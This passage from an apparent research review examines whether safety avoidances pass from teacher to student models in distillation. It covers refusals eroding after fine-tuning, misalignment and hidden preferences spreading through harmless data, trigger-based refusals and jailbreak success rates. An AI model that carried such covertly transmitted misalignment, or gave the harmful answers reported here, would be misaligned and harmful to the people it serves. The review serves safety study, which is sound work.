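Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, came closer to that comparison. Each of their five models learned from a copy of itself that had extra safety instructions in its prompt. One version of each student trained on finished answers written in advance under such instructions. The other, on-policy version wrote its own answers and received the teacher's probabilities for every token. Both versions used prompts from the same source. On a 100-point scale that penalises both harmful answers and needless refusals, the on-policy students scored 4.0 points higher on average.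 The lead was 8.9 points for the weakest model and 0.3 for the largest Qwen model, whose on-policy version gave harmful answers slightly more often but refused fewer harmless requests. Since the two versions differed both in the signal they received and in the situations where they were taught, the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

Teacher and student differed most in the first ten tokens of an answer, where a model commits to refusing or complying. The on-policy students also did best against attacks that force an answer to begin with an unsafe phrase. These attacks succeeded less often against the on-policy version of all five models, with the success rate falling from 14.3% to 3.6% for the weakest and to zero for two others. However, the on-policy version was less safe in three of the five models against attacks in which another model keeps revising the request.

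The teacher must also avoid the danger itself in the situations where it guides the student. Fu and colleagues found that the more often a safety instruction turned the teacher's own unsafe answers into safe ones, the better the student it trained. According to *EOPSA* (2026), once a student has begun an unsafe answer, the teacher's guidance breaks down later in the text.

### Refusals that wear off

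A student may learn to avoid something, then stop avoiding it as soon as someone trains the student for another task. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested this with a teacher whose developers had built safety into its original training, partly by rewriting harmful web pages as refusals or educational articles. The student had the same design but ordinary original training.

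One student trained on text the teacher wrote and another on text it wrote itself, and both received the teacher's probabilities. All the models also had conventional safety training. The researchers then trained each model on harmless school mathematics and tested it again on four sets of harmful requests. The average attack success rates are shown below.

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
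| --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student with conventional safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student taught on the teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student taught on its own text | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student taught on its own text by a conventional teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% |

The student taught on the teacher's text and the one taught on its own text were almost equally safe before the mathematics training. Afterwards, the one taught on the teacher's text gave three times as many harmful answers as the other. On-policy training isn't enough by itself, since a teacher with only conventional safety training produced a student whose refusals wore off just as badly (last row).

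To find the reason, Shang and colleagues examined points where the original student would have written a harmful word. On-policy training lowered the probability of several such words almost to the teacher's level, while training on the teacher's text lowered it much less. They attribute this difference to the teacher's text missing unsafe states that the student reaches on its own. However, the on-policy student was trained with reverse KL and the other with forward KL, so the choice of states may not account for the whole gap.

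The student averaged 48.2% on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 27.4% for the teacher, so it didn't have to take on the teacher's weaknesses. The same small teacher also helped larger students from another model family. After the mathematics training, attacks on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 11.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for one that had only conventional safety training.

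The protection was much weaker when the later training included harmful data. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics with harmful questions and answers, and used a different set of test questions. With 10% harmful data, the attack success rate was 51.0% for the on-policy student and 57.4% for the conventionally trained student. At 20% and above, the two students were about equally unsafe, though the teacher's own rate at 20% was only 23.2%.

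## Whether avoidances travel through data that has nothing to do with danger

If a teacher's caution leaves traces in everything it does, a student might learn to avoid a danger from transfer data that doesn't involve that danger. Other traits do pass between models in this way. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named the effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises an experiment in which a language model that preferred one animal wrote sequences of numbers that never mentioned the animal, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal.

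If avoidances transfer this way, a student could become safer at cliff edges by learning arithmetic from a teacher that avoids them, even if neither the loss nor the transfer data included cliff edges.

### Digits learned from meaningless outputs

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with the usual ten outputs, one per digit, and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten usual outputs, so the extra ones change only because all the outputs share internal layers. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match the three extra outputs. It is not trained on any labels or on the teacher's scores for the digits, yet it identifies over half of the test digits correctly (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026), compared with about 10% for guessing.

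*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the experiment 100 times, training each student on images of random noise. The students averaged 55% accuracy, ranging from 26% to 76%. For this to work, the teacher and student must start from the same weights. In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), accuracy was 75.2% when they did and 9.5% when they didn't.

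To see why, let Δ be the change in weights that turned the starting network into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each extra output. For a small change, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training on the squared error then changes the student's weights by

η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with Δ is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. So whatever inputs and outputs the student trains on, a small first step never takes it away from the teacher's direction. If the two networks start from different weights, the gap between them also includes the difference between two random starting points, and closing some of that gap need not teach the student anything about digits.

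This argument covers only the first step. Kitkana and Arora measured the rest of the training and found that 78% of the steps pointed towards better digit recognition. The agreement was very weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but its effect accumulated. When they removed this component from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. A developer therefore can't tell from the distillation loss whether a trait has passed to the student.

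For a careful walker, Δ would be the change in weights that made it careful. A copy of the original model that learned arithmetic from this walker would move some way along Δ, but perhaps not far. If Δ hardly affects arithmetic, JΔ is close to zero, and so is the push along Δ.

### Transfer between different models

Li and colleagues found a strong effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model named the cat as its favourite animal 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% of the time after training on numbers generated by a teacher, a copy of the same model that favoured cats. When the teacher generated answers to medical questions instead, the rate after training was 34.3%.

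Tang and colleagues tested whether teacher and student must share starting weights for a preference to transfer. They trained pairs of small, 160-million-parameter language models on number sequences and counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% did, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the two had different starting weights and had read their original training data in a different order, 19% did, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. A preference can therefore transfer without shared starting weights, but the effect of sampled numbers is then usually small.

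Soft labels transferred preferences between different models more reliably. The students wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of this transfer was visible in the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher had become over a hundred times as likely to rank bear-related words among its ten most probable next tokens, even in text about other things. When Tang and colleagues kept only the top ten tokens and removed animal names from the loss, the transfer dropped sharply. Some remained between copies of the same model, but there was almost none from the 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one.

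This route transmits likes much better than dislikes. Suppose a new liking raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred. A student that still gives it one in a million has a forward KL of about 0.08, which is a clear signal. If a new dislike instead lowers the probability from one in a million to one in a billion, the forward KL is only about a millionth. An avoidance would therefore have to travel mainly through its side effects on other words, which seem to transfer best between models with a common origin.

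### Why sampled tokens need so much data

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared hard and soft labels in a setting where they knew exactly what the student should learn. Their teacher was a frozen language model plus a steering vector, a list of 3,584 numbers added to the model's internal state at every token. They fitted the vector so that the model answered questions with a chosen animal, such as a cat, and then had the teacher write number sequences. The student was the same frozen model with its own vector, which started at zero and was the only part training could change. The cosine similarity between the two vectors measures how much of the trait the student recovered.

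Students trained on the teacher's full distributions recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while those trained on sampled tokens fell well short even after tens of thousands. Both kinds of student were trained on the same text, so the small datasets must have contained enough information about the trait.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the sampled labels. In their approximation, each training step changes the student's vector, Δs, by

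η [F(Δt − Δs) − ξ]

Here Δt is the teacher's vector, and ξ is the average error from training on sampled tokens instead of probabilities, which is zero with soft labels. F, the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly each direction of the vector affects the model's predictions about numbers. In a direction with sensitivity λ, the student recovers a share 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the teacher's vector after k steps. As k increases, the variance of the noise error grows towards 1/(Nλ), where N is the number of training tokens.

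For example, let η be 0.5 and N be 10,000. In a direction with a sensitivity of 1, the student recovers 99.9% of the vector in ten steps, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. In a direction with a sensitivity of 0.01, it recovers 5% in ten steps and needs about a thousand to reach 99%. By then the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Training long enough to learn the parts of a trait that barely affect number sequences therefore also lets noise build up in those parts. More passes over the same data don't reduce this noise, so reducing it takes more data.

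The experiments fit this account. When the student trained on sampled tokens with 500 sequences, its error began to rise after 100 steps. With 8,000 sequences, its error kept falling until step 880. Drawing many continuations of the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, so a developer who can't see a teacher's probabilities can get some of the benefit of having them by sampling repeatedly from the same prompts.

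This is strong evidence for soft labels, and it may matter especially for avoidance. A fear of cliffs presumably has very little effect on how a teacher continues a list of numbers, and sampled labels do worst when a trait has so little effect. But the student had only one vector to learn, and the trait was giving a particular answer rather than avoiding one. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their account holds when training changes a model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also found that vectors of this kind don't explain the digit experiment, since students that could adjust only their bias terms stayed near 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning does provide some support for the finding about data. Using soft labels, Tang and colleagues trained on a few hundred pieces of text, reused many times, and got about 90% of the transfer they saw with 20,000.

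### Bad behaviour from harmless prompts

A liking for cats is convenient to measure but has little to do with safety. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested a more serious trait, misalignment, in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made misaligned teachers by training safe language models on harmful answers of a single kind, such as bad medical advice, which made the teachers behave badly on other subjects too. Each student was a copy of the original safe model.

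The students trained on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 subjects, in one of three ways:

- The student imitated the teacher's written answers.
- The student read those answers and matched the teacher's full distribution at every token, using forward KL.
- The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher gave only its probability for each token the student had chosen. The loss was an estimate of reverse KL.

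For the first two methods, another language model removed any answer that wasn't clearly safe and coherent. Askin and colleagues also repeated the training with 7,500 mathematics problems. They measured the share of test answers that were coherent but unsafe, untrue or unhelpful. The table shows averages over four Llama teachers, which gave such answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

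| What the student received | Trained on harmless prompts | Trained on mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full distributions | 71.5% | 31.8% |

All the students became much worse, even those trained only on mathematics. On the harmless prompts, both kinds of scores transmitted more than text did, and full distributions transmitted the most. That lead disappeared over all twelve Llama teachers and a wider set of tests, where full distributions gave 39.9%, on-policy scores 41.2% and text 29.8%. Scoring only the tokens a student chooses can evidently transmit as much as scoring the whole vocabulary.

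Filtering made almost no difference to on-policy training. Askin and colleagues removed the student's unsafe answers before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of its answers. The Llama students gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter. In another test, the student read the correct solutions supplied with 2,000 mathematics problems while a misaligned teacher provided the distributions. It then gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions. The teacher wrote none of the supplied solutions, so the trait must have passed through its distributions.

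The mathematics results also show that the choice of prompts matters a lot. The maths students had over six times as many training examples as the others but picked up far less of the trait. The harmless prompts were still related to the behaviour in question, because they asked for things like advice and tutoring, where a bad teacher would often have leaned towards a different answer. Askin and colleagues used the same 240 prompts elsewhere in the study to bring out misaligned answers.

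### Restoring safe behaviour

The most important test for avoidance is the reverse one, in which Askin and colleagues took students that had learned to give harmful answers and trained them on the harmless prompts with the original safe model as the teacher. All three methods brought the students' behaviour close to the safe model's. Training on full distributions cut the rate of misaligned answers from 75.3% to 0.4% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

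Matching the safe teacher's distributions worked even on harmful text. The researchers trained the student to match them on 800 of the harmful examples that had corrupted it, and the rate fell to 3.3% for Llama and 0.4% for Qwen. The same examples used as hard labels would have taught the student to do harm, so what it learned here depended on whether it was trained on the teacher's choices or its probabilities.

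These students, however, were recovering an avoidance they had before a short course of harmful training. Askin and colleagues suggest that the students' extensive earlier safety training may explain why safe teachers succeeded completely while misaligned ones succeeded only in part. Even without a teacher's scores, fine-tuning on good answers to almost any one kind of question, such as sports summaries, brought the rate close to zero.

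The teacher and student also came from the same model, which may explain why the result looks so different from what Budathoki and colleagues found. Their students lost some of their refusals on harmless data, even though the teachers were safe. Those teachers were larger than the students, so they couldn't have shared starting weights with them.

### How much of a lost refusal passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how transfer depends on how much the teacher was changed in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting a "refusal direction" from its internal activations at five strengths. At each strength, the teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and they trained a copy of the original model on the answers. The transfer ratio is the increase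 in the student's attack success rate over that of a student of the unaltered teacher, divided by the increase in the teacher's own rate.

| Strength of the change | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | | |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
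| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student kept nearly all its refusals until its teacher had lost almost all of them, while the Qwen student's refusals declined steadily. König and colleagues think that Llama's safety training may resist the change up to a point. The figures come from only 100 harmful requests per model, and at the greatest strength 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled.

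Even training on top choices for harmless prompts can therefore weaken an avoidance. But the experiment only removed refusals. It doesn't show that a student with no refusals could gain them from a teacher's harmless answers, and losing a trained restraint may well be easier than developing one.

### Caution learned from science questions

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a teacher's acceptance or avoidance of risk passes to students from different model families. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 22 short scenarios that each end in a decision. One version learned to accept a risk of harming people in order to reach a goal, and the other learned to avoid it. Both versions and the original model then answered thousands of science questions and other reasoning problems. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three models answered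 correctly, so each teacher's students saw the same questions and equally correct solutions.

The test, ManagerBench, puts a model in charge of an operation and has it choose between its objective and people's safety. Harm avoidance is the share of cases in which it chooses the safe option. The original teacher scored 50.6%, the harm-accepting one 24.9% and the harm-avoiding one 56.3%. The table shows the scores of two of the students.

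| Student and training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, teacher's text | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, teacher's text | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, scores alone | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, scores alone | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

Among students trained on text, those taught by the harm-avoiding teacher and those taught by the harm-accepting teacher differed by 27.7 points for Qwen2.5 and 23.5 for Granite. This is the best evidence that training on answers unrelated to harm can make a student more averse to it. Granite comes from a different developer than the teacher, so the effect doesn't depend on a shared model.

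The students may have learned something broader than an aversion to harming people. In ManagerBench's control cases, where only property is at risk, the students of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the practical option less often than before training. Tang and Yen interpret the results as a shift in the balance between safety and getting things done. On the cliff path, such a student might step off the edge less often but also turn back from safe paths.

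The last two rows of the table come from on-policy training, with the teacher scoring only the tokens the student chose. The harm-accepting teacher lowered the student's harm avoidance by 6 or 7 points compared with the original teacher. The harm-avoiding teacher raised it by 3.0 points for Granite and only 0.3 for Qwen2.5. So scores alone transmitted a willingness to accept harm much more clearly than an aversion to it. This may be partly because the harm-avoiding teacher differed from the original by less than 6 points, while the harm-accepting one differed by more than 25.

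Tang and Yen looked for what carries the effect in text by identifying divergence tokens, where the two modified teachers would write different words after the same text. These made up about 2% of the tokens and were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of other tokens at random had no such effect. Rewriting the answers with another model didn't remove the gap. So a developer can't reliably remove the trait by editing or filtering the text, and a student can apparently pick up a teacher's caution even from paraphrased answers.

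Later safety training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. Tang and Yen used DPO to train students of the original and harm-accepting teachers on general safety comparisons. Harm avoidance rose in all the students. The difference between the two teachers' students shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5 and from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite.

The effect was much weaker with a second family of teachers, built from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The three Granite students hardly differed, and the Qwen2.5 students were not consistently in the expected order. Tang and Yen didn't establish why.

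They also found no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests. This is weak evidence against transfer, because the teachers' own refusal rates hardly differed. On one set of requests, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%. But the result does show that an aversion to harm in one kind of decision can pass to a student without making it more cautious in others.

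### A single score for each answer

The least informative signal that researchers have tested is a single score for a whole piece of text. Developers often train a language model by having another model, the judge, score several attempts at a task, and then making the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave the judge a favourite animal and had the student write lists of numbers or invented syllables. Each text's score was the log probability that the judge assigned to it.

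Of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, animals and type of text, 17 showed reliable transfer. The effects were small. When two judges favoured different animals, the relative probability that their students gave to the two names differed by 2% to 18%, which rarely changed the students' answers. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the score on which the judges disagreed, and the transfer disappeared.

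The trait passes only if the judge happens to favour strings that also become more likely as the student's preference for the animal grows. Judges built on a different model favoured different strings, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them. With judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, six of twelve combinations showed a clear shift at the end of training, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it.

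One of their tests changed the judge's instructions from loving an animal to hating it, and the judge's preferences among lists of numbers stayed largely the same. Those preferences depended mostly on whether the instructions mentioned the animal at all. Of six combinations, transfer occurred in five when the judge was told to love the animal, three when it was told to hate the animal and two when the instructions mentioned the animal neutrally. A judge told to dislike something may therefore reward much the same text as one told to like it, and a student could learn to associate the judge's scores with that thing without learning to avoid it.

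## How to test whether a student has learned an avoidance

Developers usually judge a distilled student by its average score, how often its top choice matches the teacher's, and its overall KL divergence from the teacher. A student can do very well on all three without having learned an important avoidance.

Suppose one state in a thousand is a cliff edge with a fatal drop. A student copies the teacher perfectly everywhere else, but at the edge it steps off on one in ten visits. Its top choice there is still "walk on", so it agrees with the teacher's top choice in every state. Its forward KL at the edge is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, but this adds only 0.0001 to the average over all states. The student loses about 11 in value per visit to the edge, but only 0.011 per state on average, compared with a value of about 9.5 for the teacher's choices.

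Real models can also differ in ways that a standard test doesn't show. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on the usual test, but from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object. In those pairs, a model must recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

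### Testing choice, ranking and severity

A student may have learned not to take an action, to rank it below the alternatives, or to judge how bad it is. Each needs its own test.

To measure how often a student takes a forbidden action, a researcher should place the student directly in the dangerous state. Rusu and colleagues similarly started Atari games from positions that human experts had reached, to check that students hadn't just memorised sequences of moves.

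The test also needs states where the action is acceptable, because a student that never does anything would otherwise pass. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, gave students 100 tasks where they could delete something or take a reversible step, such as archiving it. They added 20 tasks that forbade deletion and 20 that required it. The harm-avoidance benchmark that Tang and Yen used has control cases for the same reason. Dang and colleagues also trained control students, whose teacher had learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible tools. Without these control students, an effect of the training format could look like something learned from a destructive teacher.

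Researchers also need to recognise an avoidance that the student words differently from the teacher. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as a particular number. When they counted only answers with the teacher's exact refusal sentence, every student scored 0%. The students had paraphrased the refusal, and a language model judging the same answers found refusals in up to 85.5% of them.

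A researcher can test the ranking by removing the better options, as the rockfall did for the student that scored the four actions on the cliff 10, 4, 1 and 3. If the scores are visible, the researcher can instead count how many safe actions the student scores above the forbidden one. That student scored two of the three safe actions above it. This count is more informative about avoidance than Kendall's tau, which gives every pair of actions equal weight.

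Testing severity is easy if the student outputs action values. Otherwise, the researcher can offer it gambles, such as the short cut across loose stones. If the walker falls with probability r and a fall is worth D, the short cut (worth 14 without a fall) is as good as walking on (worth 10) when

(1 − r) × 14 + r × D = 10, so D = 14 − 4/r

A student should take the short cut until the risk reaches 11.8% if it has learned about the broken leg, or 3.5% if it has learned about the fatal fall. A student that switches at 5% is treating the fall as worth −66. The student must understand the stated risk, and it might refuse the short cut only because the path is unfamiliar, so the test should include gambles with a mild worst outcome.

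### How many trials

The number of trials needed to tell two rates apart, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each student. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power).

| Rates to tell apart | Trials per student |
| --- | --- |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
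| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |
| 2 and 4 in ten million | 120 million |

A test with 100 harmful requests, a common size, can barely distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 25%. A student that never takes the forbidden action in n trials could still take it at a rate of about 3/n. This formula assumes independent trials, so repeating the same few tasks provides less information than using new ones.

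If the forbidden action is a single move or token, the researcher can read its probability from the student's output without running any trials. The probability of a harmful answer several hundred tokens long is harder to measure, because such an answer can take countless forms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, then sampled from the altered model. To correct for the change, they counted each harmful answer as p/q, where p is the original model's probability of writing it and q is the altered model's. In the cliff example, if the original student steps off one time in 10,000 and the altered student steps off half the time, each fall counts as 0.0002, and the average over all trials is 0.0001, the original student's true rate.

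This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. It works well only if the altered model gives the harmful answers that the original would give. For even rarer outputs, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops methods that split a rare event into a series of more likely steps.

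### How many students

Testing one student 23,500 times gives a good estimate for that student, but not for the training method. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) separate the variation in one student's answers from the variation between students trained the same way. They distilled GPT-2 into a smaller language model several times, adding a little noise to the student's starting weights. Even small changes to these weights could make the students less like the teacher and less like one another. The same kind of noise hardly affected much smaller networks.

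Cui and Pei trained 20 language-model students from the same starting weights on the same teacher answers, and the students came out nearly alike. Repeating a run without changing the seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) can therefore make a method look more reliable than it is. For language models, Cui and Pei advise averaging results over several sets of starting weights.

Students trained with the same recipe can differ greatly in unsafe behaviour. Three such students in Dang and colleagues' study chose a destructive action first in 8.8% to 59.8% of trials. With 500 trials per student, that range is too wide to be explained by chance in the testing. Some of it may come from the training data, since the filter for destructive words left between 64 and 245 examples per student. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested whether training on insecure code makes models misbehave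 on unrelated subjects, and found that only 2 of 12 open models did so consistently across seeds.

Detecting a difference of δ between two training methods takes about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² students per method, even with unlimited trials per student, where σ is the standard deviation among students of the same kind. The standard deviation among those three students was about 26 percentage points, so detecting a 20-point difference would take about 26 students per method.

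Three students are also too few to measure the standard deviation σ reliably. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a Greek-language reasoning model three times with different seeds. The estimate was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, so detecting a 5-point difference could take from about 3 to 480 students per method.

### Errors that ordinary use hides

If a student always takes its highest-scoring action, its behavior may not reveal serious errors in its other scores. For example, a student might learn the right scores for the three safe actions but give the fatal step −5 instead of −100. It never steps off when it always takes its top choice. When it samples its actions at a temperature of 1, it steps off about twice in ten million visits. At a temperature of 2 it does so about three times in 10,000, and at 5 about 2.4% of the time. A teacher with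 the correct score would step off only about once in seven billion visits at a temperature of 5. Raising the temperature can therefore reveal in a few hundred trials that the student's score for the fatal step is too high.

Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained language models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5 7B had the same 1.6% rate under the first method, but a lower rate of 63.9% under the second. The judge's mistakes could inflate the rates from sampling, because a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. This judge probably makes mistakes less often than that,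 since it flagged only 17.9% of requests for the safest model.

Raising the temperature can make a model's answers less consistent without making more of them harmful. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four language models 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision between repetitions for 5.1% of requests at a temperature of 0 and 23.6% at 1. But the models complied least often at 1, perhaps because their answers were less coherent. Tests at high temperatures should therefore count incoherent answers separately from refusals.

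A planner, a program that looks ahead through possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted result, can expose errors that even sampling would miss. If a student gives one terrible action a high value, its own policy may never take that action, but a planner that compares the student's values will choose it.

MuZero, a program that learns to play games such as Go and chess, usually searches in a way that favours actions to which its policy gives a high probability. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that performance collapsed when MuZero used a search that tries every action instead. This happened even with an exact simulator, so the fault lay in MuZero's learned values. The paper suggests that these values are less accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023)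 likewise found that MuZero's predictions became less accurate for behaviour unlike its own, and that its policy steered the search towards actions it could predict better. MuZero learns from its own games, but a student that learns values from a teacher's usual actions could have the same weakness.

Such errors can go unnoticed in language models too. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched exhaustively for the translation that a model scored highest and found that it was empty for more than half of the sentences. The usual search, which follows only a limited number of promising partial translations, rarely found these empty translations.

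### An experiment to separate the four views

The experiment needs a teacher with known action values. A grid world, a simulated map of squares, is a good setting because a computer can calculate the value of every action exactly. The map would have ordinary paths, drops that break a leg and drops that kill. The teacher would choose actions by softmax.

The teacher's choices should come from a network trained to reproduce the softmax probabilities of its values. If the teacher applied softmax directly to the values, its logits and value vectors would be almost the same target. Training the network would leave its lowest logits poorly determined, as in a language model, while the calculated values would remain exact.

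The students would differ in three respects:

- **Target:** one sampled action per state, the teacher's probabilities, its logits or the value vector.
- **Transfer data:** a set of states that includes cliff edges, or one that replaces them with the same number of ordinary squares.
- **Size:** a network that can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly, or one that is too small to do so.

This gives 16 groups, each with at least ten students trained from different seeds. Every student would train on the same number of states, and the researchers would fix the states in advance so that the choice of target couldn't affect them. A value vector would still provide more numbers per state than a sampled action, which is part of the dispute. An extra group trained on many sampled actions per state would show how much of any advantage comes from less noise. Another group could learn from marked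 comparisons at the edge, to test direct teaching.

All the students would then face the same tests at both kinds of drop. The table shows what supporters of each view should expect.

| Students and data | Choices are enough | Probabilities are best | Values are best | Teach avoidances directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, with edges | All four targets give equally few falls | Probabilities and logits give better rankings than sampled actions | Only value vectors reliably teach severity | Few falls on average, but some unsafe students with every target |
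| Small, with edges | Still no clear difference in falls | Probabilities and logits give fewer falls than sampled actions | Value vectors give the fewest fatal falls | Falls remain with every target |
| Large, without edges | No target does better than sampled actions | Probabilities and logits prevent many falls | Value vectors prevent the most falls | No target prevents falls reliably |
| Small, without edges | No target does better than sampled actions | A smaller advantage for probabilities and logits | A smaller advantage for value vectors | No target prevents falls reliably |

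The small students trained with edges would best test whether values direct a student's limited capacity towards the worst mistakes. The large students trained without edges would show whether any of the signals can teach a student about a danger missing from the data.

The experiment is practical because the networks are small and researchers can read the probability of a fall directly. For the same reason, it wouldn't answer the question for language models, where students seem to vary more.

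### What earlier studies have covered

Rusu and colleagues compared three kinds of target, but only by game score. Among their smaller students trained on soft labels, networks with 4% of the teacher's parameters averaged 84% of its score. Ruoss and colleagues measured rankings and compared targets on equal amounts of data, but didn't test soft labels or logits. Hinton and colleagues removed digits from the transfer data, but only for students trained on soft labels.

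Mansurov and colleagues came closest to the full design. They trained students on their teachers' text or probabilities, using either number sequences or ordinary questions. None of the training examples contained the complete trigger with a refusal. The table shows how often the students refused when the trigger was a combination of common words.

| Student | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Questions, text | Questions, probabilities |
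| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B (teacher's size) | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B (teacher's size) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Before distillation, the students refused at most 1.5% of these requests. Training on probabilities transmitted the refusals far better than training on text, but only when the students trained on ordinary questions. The words in this trigger were common in the transfer data, and students trained on probabilities and ordinary questions refused 57.5% of the time. With three less common triggers, they refused 22% of the time on average. So it seems to help if the transfer data contain at least parts of the situation in which the teacher refuses.

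The larger students may have done better because they started from the same model as their teacher, not because of their size. The students trained on text had only 3,000 examples, which may have been too few to learn from sampled tokens. Most results come from one student per condition. The teacher also refuses with high probability when it sees the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student can learn how its teacher ranks actions the teacher almost never takes.
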